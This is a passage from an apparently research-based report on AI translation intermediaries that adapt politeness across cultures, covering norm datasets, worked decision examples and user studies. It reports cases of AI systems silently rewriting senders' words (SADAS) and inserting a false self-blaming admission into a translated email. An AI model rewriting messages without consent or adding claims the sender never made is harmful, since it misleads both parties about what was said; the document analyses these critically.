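In the main test, GPT-4o received each review with the reader's country and taste in books, and had to predict what cultural difficulties the reader would have. About half of its predictions matched passages that readers had marked (precision 0.49), and it caught about two-thirds of those passages (recall 0.65). Recall was similar for all three countries. These scores could be acceptable for a reading assistant, since readers can easily skip an unnecessary footnote, but people in a meeting would soon tire of an interpreter that interrupted this often for no reason. The task was also easier than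 an intermediary's in one respect, because readers know when they don't recognise a name, whereas the manager who read "It is possible" would not have noticed anything to mark.

Other researchers have built datasets of conversations labelled for norms. For *NORMDIAL*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 4,231 dialogues around Chinese or American norms for things like apologies, requests and compliments. ChatGPT then labelled each turn as following the norm, violating it or irrelevant to it, and people checked 200 dialogues in each language. ChatGPT caught most violations (85.6% in Chinese and 98.8% in English), but only about half of the turns it labelled as violations were violations. Many of the false alarms only set the scene for the violation.

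*RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) goes beyond detecting violations. It contains 9,258 dialogues about Chinese norms, 512 of them written by people, and sets four tasks: find the violation, judge whether its impact is high or low, repair it, and justify the repair. Judging the impact is especially useful to an intermediary, which should not interrupt over minor violations. Without training on the data, ChatGPT did poorly even at naming the type of norm involved, scoring 46 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. People found the labelling hard too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the inspectors' agreement was 0.55 on the type of norm and 0.68 on whether a turn violated it.

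*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) added Korean and a new type of dialogue, in which someone breaks a norm and then makes amends. In its 10,800 dialogues, the most common repair in English was an explanation, then an apology, then an offer to make up for the harm. In Chinese the apology came first, and in Korean an expression of empathy came before both the apology and the explanation. Each of these sequences made up only about a third of the repairs in its language. GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues, and native speakers or cultural experts checked the norms behind them, so the sequences show how a model portrays the three cultures and are weak evidence of how people in them apologise. Still, training on the data seems to help. In a blind comparison on 100 conversations that began with a violation, judges preferred a model trained on NormGenesis to one trained on NormDial 82% of the time.

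All three datasets are limited because each dialogue has only one culture's norms as its standard, so a turn either follows the norm or breaks it. In a norm conflict, the same turn can follow one culture's norm and break the other's, and the intermediary has to notice that both standards apply. *Cultural Compass* (2026) partly addresses this by having one model pick out the norms relevant to a conversation before a second model checks for violations.

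Models have improved at the simpler task. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o judged text scenarios about five norms with 98.75% accuracy. But a designer can't predict from this score how a model will do with an unfamiliar norm. *JuICE* (2026) also found that models used as judges consistently miss deeper cultural errors that local residents readily spot.

### A worked example: "It is possible"

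In the deadline example from *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025), an American employee might answer "No", while a Japanese colleague may signal hesitation with *kanō desu*, "It is possible". In a similar case from Charlebois (2003), an American hears "that will be a little difficult" as a potential acceptance. But some people who say "It is possible" mean it literally.

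Suppose the intermediary has ruled out a translation error and puts the probability of a refusal at 0.3. Passing on a refusal as a yes costs 10, because the manager will count on a report that isn't coming. Passing on a yes as a refusal costs 4, because the manager makes other arrangements for nothing. Asking the colleague costs 1 in time and settles the matter. All these figures are invented. The expected loss of each option is its cost multiplied by the probability of being wrong:

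- Pass it on as a yes: 0.3 × 10 = 3
- Pass it on as a refusal: 0.7 × 4 = 2.8
- Ask: 1

The intermediary should therefore ask. The result doesn't depend much on the guess of 0.3, since asking is the best option for any probability between 0.1 and 0.75.

But asking can have drawbacks besides the delay. A blunt "Do you mean no?" pushes the colleague into the open refusal that the soft answer was meant to avoid. The colleague may also repeat the polite yes, as one would expect under customs with several rounds of courtesy, such as *taarof*. The table shows how these drawbacks affect the expected losses.

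| Situation | Pass on as yes | Pass on as refusal | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking costs 1 and settles the matter | 3 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Asking also costs 2 in face | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| No loss of face, but half of those who mean no repeat the yes | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a loss of 1 in face | 3 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

In the second and fourth rows, asking is no longer worthwhile, and passing on a refusal is narrowly the best option. An interpreter still shouldn't report a refusal that nobody has stated. It can keep the doubt in its translation and let the manager decide whether to follow up.

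Better still, the intermediary can ask in a way that risks less loss of face. "What time would suit you for the report?" lets the colleague answer "six" without refusing anything, and "six" is harder to misread than another "possible". In a text exchange, the intermediary can also ask the colleague privately before the manager sees a reply, if both parties have agreed to this.

The sums involve an unstated choice about whose losses count. A missed deadline hurts the manager, while losing face hurts the colleague. An interpreter serving both has to count both losses, whereas the manager's delegate might be tempted to ignore the colleague's.

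### Guessing a person's norms from a group

The 0.3 is the least reliable number in the example. An intermediary that has never dealt with the colleague would have to base it on the colleague being Japanese, or merely writing in Japanese. As with the two countries' honor scores earlier, a national average can be real and still predict individuals badly. Language is often a worse guide than nationality, since people in many countries speak Arabic, English or Spanish.

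Models don't estimate the averages well either. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviors were in 10 situations each. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half the size found in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be perfect. They did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behavior such as talking. None of them reproduced the survey's difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

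Leaving nationality out doesn't make a model neutral. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own picture of the United States. For the fourth model, the United States was the second-closest match.

Stereotyping does harm even when the average is right. If a Japanese colleague's "It is possible" has a 0.3 probability of meaning no, an intermediary that reported every one as a refusal would be right about 30 colleagues in 100 and would misreport the other 70. All of these mistakes would affect Japanese colleagues, and others would stop taking their yes for a yes. When the penalty for asking is too high to justify it, a tiny difference in the estimated probability can also change what the intermediary reports. With a penalty of 3, the better choice is to report a yes at 0.28 but a refusal at 0.29, and nobody can estimate a stranger's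 intentions that precisely from their nationality.

Knowledge about a group still has some use. Saha and colleagues found almost no agreement among readers from the same country about which passages were hard in general, and slightly more (0.11 to 0.14, where 1 is full agreement) about the cultural ones. They suggest using group knowledge only until a system knows something about the individual. In the deadline example, group knowledge could prompt the intermediary to ask a question it would otherwise have missed, but the intermediary shouldn't use it to decide what to tell the manager.

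Users can also state their preferences in advance, but the questions put to them should be concrete. When Saha and colleagues asked participants in a pilot for their study what they found unfamiliar given their cultural background, the participants struggled to generalise about their culture. "If you can't meet a deadline, how would you say so?" is easier to answer than "Is your communication style indirect?"

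The intermediary can also learn from what the colleague does. Suppose it starts with a 0.3 probability that "It is possible" means no, and gives that guess the weight of ten earlier replies, three of them refusals. If the colleague then says "It is possible" twenty times and delivers every time, the estimate falls to 3 in 30, or 0.1, and asking for clarification is no longer worthwhile. If the guess has the weight of only two earlier replies, four deliveries are enough to reach 0.1. The lower weight makes more sense because nationality is such weak evidence.

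Some models can already adapt in this way within a conversation. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated group chats where the other members followed an unstated norm and reacted when the model broke it. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro adjusted significantly more than the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But the chat members shared one norm and showed their displeasure. A colleague who says "It is possible" to avoid an open refusal may be just as reluctant to tell the intermediary that it has misunderstood.

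## Translating politeness: keep it, adapt it or explain it

An American employee emails her supervisor in Tokyo, calls him by his first name and asks for two more days to finish a report. The supervisor may find a close, error-free Japanese translation disrespectful, even though the two don't disagree about anything, because a Japanese subordinate would write to him quite differently.

An intermediary that foresees this can keep the employee's manner, including the use of a first name, or adapt it to the supervisor's norms. It can also keep the manner and explain it, for example by adding that many American employees call their managers by their first names.

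If the intermediary keeps the manner, the supervisor may blame the employee for rudeness she didn't intend. Keeping it can also mislead people about facts. When a Japanese supplier apologizes several times at the start of an email about a late parcel, an American buyer may take the apologies as an admission of fault. Adapting the manner avoids both problems, but the receiver no longer sees how the sender writes, and the intermediary has to guess what social effect the sender wanted. An explanation leaves the message intact, but it takes time to read and may be wrong about this particular sender.

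### Functional equivalence, overt and covert translation

A translation is functionally equivalent to the original if it aims at the same social effect rather than the same wording. "Hi Tom" and a Japanese surname with a job title can be functionally equivalent, since each is an ordinary way for an employee to open an email to the boss. Tenzer and colleagues argue that translators of workplace email should aim for functional equivalence.

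How a translator can handle politeness depends on the type of translation, according to the linguist Juliane House in *Overt and covert translation*. An overt translation is openly a translation, and its readers know the text was addressed to another culture's audience. A covert translation reads as if it had been originally written for the receiving audience. To produce one, the translator applies what House calls a cultural filter, adjusting the text to the receiving culture's expectations. House's *Translation Quality Assessment* (2001) limits this filter to covert translation.

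Overt translation can reach only what House's followers call second-level functional equivalence, in which readers can appreciate the text's effect on its original audience but aren't being addressed themselves. Tabrizi and Chalak describe a translator who confused overt with covert translation. House holds that literary works need overt translation, but this translator's Persian version of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* contained many omissions and substitutions and showed signs of a cultural filter, so it failed House's criteria.

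Keeping the sender's manner is roughly like overt translation, and adapting it is roughly like covert translation. An explanation works like a footnote to an overt translation. By this reasoning, a witness statement or a politician's speech calls for overt translation, because the receiver needs to know how the speaker addressed the original audience. Covert translation suits the employee's email better, because the email addresses the supervisor directly and asks him for something.

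The fit is imperfect, though. The supervisor knows that the sender is American, so even flawless Japanese won't pass for a Japanese employee's own email. House herself describes the filter as "in principle imperfect". An email is also a record of who asked for what and why, so the intermediary can translate the greeting covertly but has to translate the reasons and promises overtly. House's distinction applies mostly to whole texts, so it gives little help with a message that needs both.

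### What interpreters change and what they leave alone

Two papers on machine interpreting, *Toward Machine Interpreting* and *Bridging the Usability Gap*, take their idea of faithfulness from the conference interpreter Roderick Jones. He holds that interpreters should say what the speaker would have said if fluent in the listener's language. Jones admits that this sounds paradoxical: "in order to be faithful to the speaker, the interpreter must betray them".

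One such betrayal is to make implied meaning explicit. In an example from *Toward Machine Interpreting*, someone asked "Are you coming to the party?" answers "I have to work", and the interpreter says "No, I have to work." The added "No" is harmless here because nearly every listener would infer it. It would do harm if the speaker had avoided the word on purpose, or if the answer could also mean yes, as with the Japanese colleague's "It is possible". Interpreters may also state that a remark was a joke, or whose opinion a sentence expresses, when listeners would otherwise miss it.

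Interpreters adjust register too. If a biologist says that a gene's expression was upregulated, they might tell a lay audience that "the activity of the gene was increased". *Bridging the Usability Gap* recommends that software do the same, matching formality and technical language to the roles of the people talking, since a patient and a company board need different renderings. For idioms and cultural references, interpreters choose between a literal version, a local equivalent and an explanation. Jones often prefers to explain, but warns that too much detail distracts listeners from the speaker's point.

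*Toward Machine Interpreting* says that an interpreter may tone down a rude remark that the speaker regrets at once, but has to translate deliberate impoliteness, dishonesty and bad arguments unchanged. This rule doesn't forbid adapting the first name in the employee's email, because although she chose her words deliberately, she meant the first name as ordinary friendliness. Adapting it preserves her intention, whereas Wang's interpreters worked against the speaker's intention when they softened the insults in the Farage speech.

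*Bridging the Usability Gap* advises systems not to over-adapt in diplomatic and strategic talk. They should neither clean up nor intensify sensitive language unless the context demands it, and should choose the least invasive option when the stakes are high. Diplomats choose how blunt to be, and the other side reads that choice as a signal. Suppose a negotiator says, "We would find it difficult to continue these talks." Translating this as "We will walk out" for a direct-speaking audience would present an ultimatum the negotiator didn't make, while "We have some concerns" would remove the warning. The safest translation keeps "difficult" and lets the other side ask what it means.

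A system can also lose such signals by accident. The same paper describes a business meeting in which the software gets the figures and names right but loses the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final. The participants interrupt, backtrack and finally switch to English.

Neither paper tests its advice on users. Much of the literature behind that advice is about conferences, where interpreters usually serve an audience rather than a single reader who might take offence. *Toward Machine Interpreting* also suggests that people might accept a silent correction from a human interpreter but not from a machine.

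### Five emails under three prompts

Tenzer and colleagues measured how much a model adapts when a user asks it to, and whether readers appreciate the result. American employees of a large technology company wrote five fictional emails from a subordinate to a supervisor. The emails asked for a deadline extension, declined a work event outside office hours, disagreed with an unrealistic timeline, apologised for sending incorrect data, and thanked the supervisor for approving a proposal. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, then translated each email into Japanese under three prompts, for a total of 15 translations.

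The plain prompt contained only a request for a translation into Japanese. The audience prompt included instructions to act as an experienced bilingual translator and use a polite, respectful tone, and it identified the writer as an American subordinate and the reader as a Japanese supervisor. The instructional prompt added a paragraph on Japanese business etiquette that covered surnames with job titles, set phrases for opening and closing, and honorific verb forms. It also described Japanese writers as avoiding direct refusals and people of lower status as apologising more when they impose on superiors.

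A native speaker of Japanese trained by the lead researcher coded the translations for formality, directness and mitigation, using a scheme by House and Dániel Kádár. In a separate experiment, 50 native speakers rated every translation from 1 to 7. They judged whether its politeness, directness and formality suited the situation, and answered five questions about whether they would do what the email asked. The table gives some of the counts and both average ratings.

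| | English originals | Plain prompt | Audience prompt | Instructional prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intensifiers, such as "terribly" | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecating phrases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Apologies placed before the main point | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Appropriateness (1–7) | – | 5.52 | 5.72 | 5.83 |
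| Willingness to comply (1–7) | – | 5.41 | 5.55 | 5.64 |

Under the plain prompt, the model kept the first names and added a respectful suffix to some of them. Under the audience prompt it used surnames, and under the instructional prompt it added the supervisor's job title and the sender's full name, which is why first names reappear in the last column. Tenzer and colleagues' counts of expressions that intensify thanks or apologies jump with the audience prompt and then level off, although they describe the increase as steady from prompt to prompt. Directness hardly changed under any prompt, even though the instructional one called for indirectness.

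Both tailored prompts scored significantly higher than the plain one on appropriateness, by 0.20 and 0.31 points. Only the instructional prompt scored significantly higher on willingness to comply, by 0.23 points. The audience prompt's smaller gain was not significant (p = 0.061). The two tailored prompts did not differ significantly on either rating.

*Management International Review* published the study in August 2026 as *Prompting for Pragmatics*. The abstract describes a threshold effect, in which readers reward some cultural adaptation but do not clearly reward more. It also reports that both tailored prompts significantly outperformed the plain one, without separating the two ratings. In the 2025 version, both significantly outperformed it only on appropriateness.

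The gains are modest, and the largest, 0.31, is a little over a third of a standard deviation. The plain translations scored well above the midpoint of 4, so they can't have struck most readers as rude. The compliance ratings are hard to interpret because readers answered the same questions about the thank-you email, which gave them little to comply with.

Telling a model in one line who is writing to whom seems to give most of the benefit of a paragraph on etiquette, at least for languages as well represented in training data as English and Japanese. Tenzer and colleagues expect less common languages to need fuller instructions. Newer models still have trouble with cultural localisation, according to Slator's *Cultural Localization Remains a Weak Spot for AI Translation, Appen Says*. The article covers a test published in February 2026 by Appen, a company that sells AI training data, in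 which seven models, including GPT-5, translated English marketing emails into 15 languages.

### Where a change of tone becomes a change of content

The deadline email shows a problem that the ratings could not. In the English version, the employee asks for two more days because a dashboard she needs is out of date. She has spoken to the colleague who owns it, who assured her it would be updated within 24 hours. She apologises for any inconvenience and promises to learn the update schedule so that she can plan her reports around it.

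Under the instructional prompt, the model added the phrase 私の確認不足, "my failure to check properly". Tenzer and colleagues count this as self-deprecation, a Japanese way of softening a request, and as evidence of successful adaptation. But it also makes the employee blame herself for the delay, when she had blamed the dashboard. A supervisor who believes the translation might check her work more closely instead of having the dashboard fixed. The readers in the experiment never saw the English, so they could not have noticed the change, and a higher rating may be partly due to an admission she never made.

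The model's choice has some merit. By promising to learn the schedule, the employee hints that she should have known it already, and a Japanese supervisor may read the statement that she failed to check it as routine humility. But she would be admitting a specific fault, not just apologizing for causing trouble. The email could also end up in a personnel file or with a manager who reads it in English translation, where it would look like a confession.

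An intermediary can catch such changes by comparing every factual claim, request, promise and admission in the original with those in the rendering. An item that appears in only one of them is a change of content if the receiver might rely on it or hold the sender to it. The intermediary can therefore add a stock opening such as "Thank you for your continued support", which no Japanese reader takes as a report on past support, but not "my failure to check properly", which is an admission. It can also trim a Japanese employee's apologies for an American manager, but it has to keep the one that admits to a wrong figure.

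Suppose the supervisor is Kenji Sato, a section chief, and the colleague with the dashboard is called Ana. Translated back into English, a version that keeps the employee's manner might read:

> Kenji, I hope you're having a good day. I'd like two more days for the report. Unfortunately, the dashboard is out of date. Ana, who owns it, has assured me that she will update it within 24 hours. Sorry for any inconvenience. I'll learn the update schedule so that I can plan my reports around it.

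A version that adapts the manner and leaves the content alone might read:

> Section Chief Sato, thank you for your continued support. I am very sorry to trouble you with this request. The dashboard that I need for the report is out of date. Ana, who owns it, has assured me that she will update it within 24 hours. Might I ask you for two more days? I will learn the update schedule so that I can plan my reports around it. Thank you for your consideration.

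This version moves the employee's own apology to the front, strengthens it, and puts the reason before the request. The cause, the length of the extension and both promises stay the same. "Has assured me" has to stay because "hopes to" would sound more modest but would weaken the colleague's promise. The original email doesn't include the supervisor's surname or title, so the intermediary needs to get them from an address book or the employee.

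The third option is to send the first version with a note:

> Note from the translation service: the sender addresses you by your first name and makes her request directly. This is an ordinary way to write to a manager in many American offices.

For a single request like this one, the second version is best. The note makes the supervisor think about etiquette when he only needs to decide about two days. If the employee wants to take some of the blame, the intermediary can suggest a sentence such as "I should have asked about the update schedule earlier", but should add it only if she agrees it is true.

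### Hidden manners and the spread of one style

One objection to adaptation is that people who only receive adapted messages don't get to know each other. The supervisor may assume that his employee has mastered Japanese etiquette, and be surprised when she calls him Kenji on their first video call. An intermediary that turns every email into the same courteous Japanese would also hide a cheerful colleague's sudden curtness, which may be a sign that something is wrong. A functionally equivalent translation of an unusually curt email has to sound unusually curt in Japanese too.

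Still, people who learn a foreign language adopt its courtesies too, and nobody feels deceived. How long the relationship will last matters more. Two strangers exchanging three emails about an invoice lose little if they never see each other's usual manner. For people who will work together for years, an early explanation is worth the interruption, because the supervisor can apply it to every later email and video call. Whether to tell the parties that the intermediary changed their words is a separate question.

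A second objection is that AI spreads one culture's style. The best recent evidence comes from *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), in which 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could edit an AI draft, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and mitigation, such as apologies and polite request forms, per 100 words.

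Without AI, the Japanese emails contained significantly more of these markers than the American ones. The direct draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70, while the indirect draft changed it by only 0.23. The indirect draft raised the Americans' count by 4.90, while the direct draft changed it by only 0.53. In both groups, drafts that clashed with the writers' own culture changed their style far more than drafts that matched it.

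Part of that contrast is arithmetic, because a mismatched draft shifts the finished email more even if the writer treats both drafts alike. Suppose a fraction r of the email comes from a draft with d markers per 100 words, and the writer supplies the rest in their usual style, with b markers per 100 words. The email then has rd + (1 − r)b markers per 100 words, which differs from the writer's usual style by r(d − b). If r is 0.9 and b is 4, a draft with 5 markers shifts the email by 0.9, and one with 9 markers shifts it by 4.5.

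People made few corrections to the drafts that didn't suit them. About 87% of the words in the Japanese participants' emails came from the draft when it was direct, compared with 90% when it was indirect. For Americans, the share was about 94% either way. These figures may overstate what happens in ordinary offices. Sakai and colleagues chose drafts with the greatest possible contrast in style, nobody sent the emails, and the analysis left out the 36% of Americans who did not call up both drafts. The drafts also differed in content. In one scenario, the direct draft told the supervisor that missing a friend's wedding was "truly not an option", while the indirect one asked for permission and called the request selfish.

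Sakai and colleagues report that Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha found in 2025 that AI autocomplete moved Indian writers towards American patterns, and that Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions while Americans accepted 19%. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) cites research showing that software for changing the style of a text often treats non-standard varieties of a language as deficiencies to correct. An intermediary that tries to improve a Nigerian or Indian sender's English before passing it on may do the same.

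But this evidence is about writing assistants, and it counts against some of the three options more than others. Adapting each message to its receiver gives the Japanese supervisor Japanese courtesies and the American manager American ones, which works against a single world style. The plain translations in the study by Tenzer and colleagues did more to spread American habits, because they brought first names into Japanese office email.

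Adaptation can still make people within a culture sound alike. Under a prompt like the instructional one, Americans writing to Japan would all send similar humble emails, even to a young Japanese manager who prefers first names. The style also depends on technical choices that users rarely see. When Sakai and colleagues compared drafts from three models, GPT-5.5 averaged 7.33 markers per 100 words and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 10.27. Prompts in Japanese produced more markers than prompts in English. Tenzer and colleagues suggest letting users select cultural profiles such as "Japanese workplace". A note of what this supervisor likes would be better, and the intermediary can start one from how he signs his emails.

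Having the sender approve the adapted version is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Participants in the email experiment kept most of what didn't suit them even though they could read every word of their drafts, and the American employee can't read the Japanese at all. The intermediary should therefore show her an English back-translation before sending the message and highlight any claim, promise or admission that was not in her email, such as "my failure to check properly".

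## Whether to tell the parties that their words were changed

Suppose the supervisor receives the adapted email, with his title at the top and the apology moved to the front. The employee can't read this version, and the supervisor can't see what she originally wrote. The designer has to decide whether the employee must approve the changes before the email is sent, and whether the supervisor is told about them. Interpreters' codes of ethics give little guidance here because their duty of accuracy forbids most such changes.

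### Four designs

If the intermediary rewrites silently, it translates the email, detects the first name and sends a more formal version. If it asks the sender first, it shows the employee the close translation and the proposed rewrite, both translated back into English, and sends the one she picks. It can also send the supervisor both versions, with the close translation below the adapted one, or send only the close translation, with a button that opens a note about American office manners.

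| Design | Who consents | Who learns what | Speed | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent rewriting | Nobody, unless the parties agreed in advance | Neither party learns of the change | A delay while the system rewrites | No loss until someone discovers a change, then doubt about earlier messages too |
| Asking the sender first | The sender | The sender sees both versions, the receiver only one | A wait for the sender's answer each time | The sender keeps control, but the receiver still can't check anything |
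| Showing the receiver both | The receiver chooses which to rely on; the sender may have no say | The receiver sees what changed | No wait for an answer, but more to read | The receiver can check the system, but also sees whatever it tried to soften |
| Leaving the message alone, with an optional note | Nobody has to approve a rewrite; the receiver decides whether to read the note | The receiver sees the sender's manner and may learn the reason for it | The fastest | Nothing is hidden, but the receiver may take offence before opening the note |

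### SADAS and the silent correction of minor violations

*SADAS* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that made this choice explicit, built for two people who share no language. The sender wears a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset that displays text over the wearer's view of the room, and holds down a button on a phone to speak. Software transcribes and translates the sentence, checks it for a norm violation and rates the impact of any violation. A high rating means the sentence would probably upset the receiver, damage the relationship or even end the negotiation.

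If the impact is low, the system plays a rewritten sentence instead of the translation, without asking. If it is high, the headset shows the sender the translation and the rewrite, with a reason for the change, and the sender chooses between them. In either case, the receiver hears only the result.

In the test, pairs of people role-played 40 conversations about Chinese norms. One person spoke English and wore the headset, and the other spoke Mandarin. The system flagged 25 minor violations and 117 serious ones. Senders accepted 56 of the 117 suggested rewrites, or 48%.

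Under the test's rules, senders were to accept a rewrite only if it was more appropriate than the translation and kept their meaning. They could therefore have refused because there was no violation, because the rewrite was no more polite, or because it changed the message, so the 61 refusals don't necessarily show that people prefer their own manner. In separate tests, about 81% of the violations the system detected were real. At that rate, false alarms would explain at most about 22 of the refusals, and poor rewrites probably explain most of the others. Hua and colleagues also treat the acceptance rate as a measure of the rewrites' quality.

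Nobody had the chance to refuse the 25 silent replacements. If senders would have refused them at the same rate, 13 of the 25 went out against the sender's wishes. Minor violations may be easier to repair, so the real number could be lower. The bigger problem is that the impact rating measures the harm the original sentence might do, not the harm a bad rewrite might do. For example, changing "We can deliver 400 units by Friday" to "We will do our best to deliver 400 units by Friday" may make the sentence slightly less abrupt, but it also removes the promise.

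Suppose that leaving the abrupt sentence alone does 1 unit of harm and accidentally weakening the promise does 20, both invented figures. If a rewrite weakens the promise with probability p, silent rewriting does 20p units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is below 5%. If the original were a serious insult that did 10 units of harm, p could be as high as 50%. Silent replacement therefore requires better rewrites for minor violations than for serious ones, yet SADAS used it for the minor ones. Responses took 6.7 seconds on average with a silent rewrite, compared with 1.5 seconds without a rewrite.

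Before the first message, the intermediary could show the employee an example and ask whether it may adapt greetings, closings and forms of address from then on. If she agrees, it doesn't need to ask each time, as long as it checks every message for changes of content and keeps a log she can open. Without her agreement, it should leave minor violations alone. Approval in advance answers the best argument for silent replacement, which is that asking about every change would be tiring. The system raised 142 flags in roughly 1,200 turns, about one turn in eight, and few people would want to approve every greeting.

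### What the sender's approval is worth

Asking the sender helps only if she can judge what she is approving. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested this in *Should I Share this Translation?* with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant decided which of 20 Spanish translations of Covid-19 guidance were safe to share with a neighbour, once without help and once with one of four aids. Half of the translations contained errors that called for a bilingual check.

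People were most accurate, at 76.5%, when they saw a table of questions about the text, each answered once from the original and once from a back-translation. Those who saw only a back-translation were right 71.6% of the time, which was not significantly different. Accuracy was 69.3% with explanations written by a language model and 64.7% with highlighted errors. The explanations also led people to abandon correct decisions in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7 to 8% for the table and the back-translation. This counts against the SADAS screen, which gives the sender a written reason for accepting the rewrite.

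For the employee's email, the table might include the question "Why is the report late?" The answer based on her original would be "The dashboard is out of date", and the answer based on a faulty rewrite would add "and I failed to check it", so she would see the false admission at once. The table would be less useful for judging tone, since much of what a Japanese honorific conveys is lost in English. Ki and colleagues tested only accuracy, and even with the best aid people were wrong about one time in four.

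People who can read and edit an AI's version of their words may still approve text that gives a false impression of them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions. A model then wrote its own version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed the model's text only 23% of the time, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases. Other people, who didn't know about the AI, rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme (by 4.5). Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme.

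Warning writers about these effects made no reliable difference to how often they edited or preferred the text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the added extremity either. Röttger and colleagues conclude that human review is a weak safeguard at best. In the email experiment by Sakai and colleagues, some people kept ill-suited drafts even though they had to confirm that they wanted to send each email to their boss.

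All these participants were approving a whole text. A narrower question would probably work better, though none of these experiments tried one. It is easier to say yes without thinking to "Send this version?" than to "This version says that you made a mistake. Did you?"

### Showing the receiver both versions

The receiver could do some of the checking instead. *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication* (Kang, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested this with GenSync, a chat program that uses GPT-4 to translate between teenage Korean slang and standard Korean. The study recruited 16 pairs of relatives, 13 parent-child and three sibling. The younger person in each pair was 11 to 19 years old, and the older was 22 to 52.

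Each pair chatted from separate rooms, using three versions of the program in random order. One gave no help, one showed only the interpreted message, and one showed the original and the interpretation together. Participants rated each version from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | No help | Interpretation only | Both | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | 3.00 | 2.62 | 3.53 | Both versions beat each of the others |
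| Closeness as a family | 3.28 | 2.59 | 3.62 | Interpretation only was lower than each of the others |
| Closeness between generations | 2.69 | 3.22 | 3.84 | All three differed |
| Usability | 3.00 | 2.59 | 3.97 | Both versions beat each of the others |

The fall in conversation quality from 3.00 to 2.62 was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that hiding the original made conversations worse than no help. People did rate conversations higher when they could see both versions. The evidence for the gain over no help is somewhat weaker than p = .018 suggests, because the analysis treated all 32 people as independent although the two in each pair rated the same conversation. Each quality in the table was also measured with a single question.

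The interviews suggest that the original mattered because people who saw only the interpretation couldn't tell whether their relative or the program was responsible for an odd message. Some older participants said that stiff, formal wording made family members sound unlike themselves, and others felt that the AI was "speaking for them".

These results may not fully carry over to parties from different cultures. The relatives shared a language, so a mother could read her son's actual words. A Japanese supervisor who knows no English could only compare the adapted version with a close translation made by the same system, which is a weaker check. The relatives' slang was also hard to understand but not necessarily offensive. If an intermediary replaces a first name with a title to avoid offense, showing the first name underneath partly defeats the purpose. Relatives also already know how the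 other person talks, whereas business partners may have only the messages. Kang and colleagues warn that the Korean emphasis on hierarchy between generations may have influenced the results.

The participants also knew that the program was rewriting their messages, so the experiment can't show what happens when people don't know. But telling a person's mistake from a machine's is at least as hard when the two people speak different languages. The supervisor should therefore see the adapted version first and be able to open the close translation when something puzzles him. The employee needs to know before she writes that he can do this.

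### What disclosure does to trust

AI rewriting can increase trust as long as readers don't know about it. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 readers 20 pence in each of four rounds and let them pass some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times the amount passed on and could return a share. Readers didn't know which writers had used AI, but they passed on 1.56 pence more to those who had. The gain was 2.49 pence for paragraphs where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and 0.58 pence where it had changed this only slightly. The paragraphs expressed British political opinions, and tone may matter differently in a Japanese office. Still, the result suggests that the extra trust came largely from an impression the writer's own words would not have given.

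Disclosure usually lowers trust. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. According to research cited in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), people who use AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to.

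*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) examined how such a label affects different kinds of message. In the main experiment, 280 people read a message from a friend they were asked to imagine, and half of them saw it with the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". On a scale from 1 to 7, the label lowered the friend's perceived warmth from 5.59 to 4.76 for a thank-you message and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology. It made no significant difference when the friend bragged or blamed the reader. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that people treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of good or bad character.

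This is a problem for an intermediary, because much of what it adds or strengthens is thanks and apologies. A general label could cancel the benefit of rewriting. But the participants most often guessed that the friend had used AI because he needed help finding the words. An American writing to someone in Japan obviously needs that help, so the penalty may be smaller for translation, though these experiments didn't test this.

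A more specific notice would probably do less damage. For the email, it could read: "The sender apologized in her own words. The translation service made the greeting and the apology more formal." The supervisor would then know that she did apologize and that the service added the formality. If she still loses some goodwill, the intermediary should not hide the change, because that goodwill would depend on his not knowing about it.

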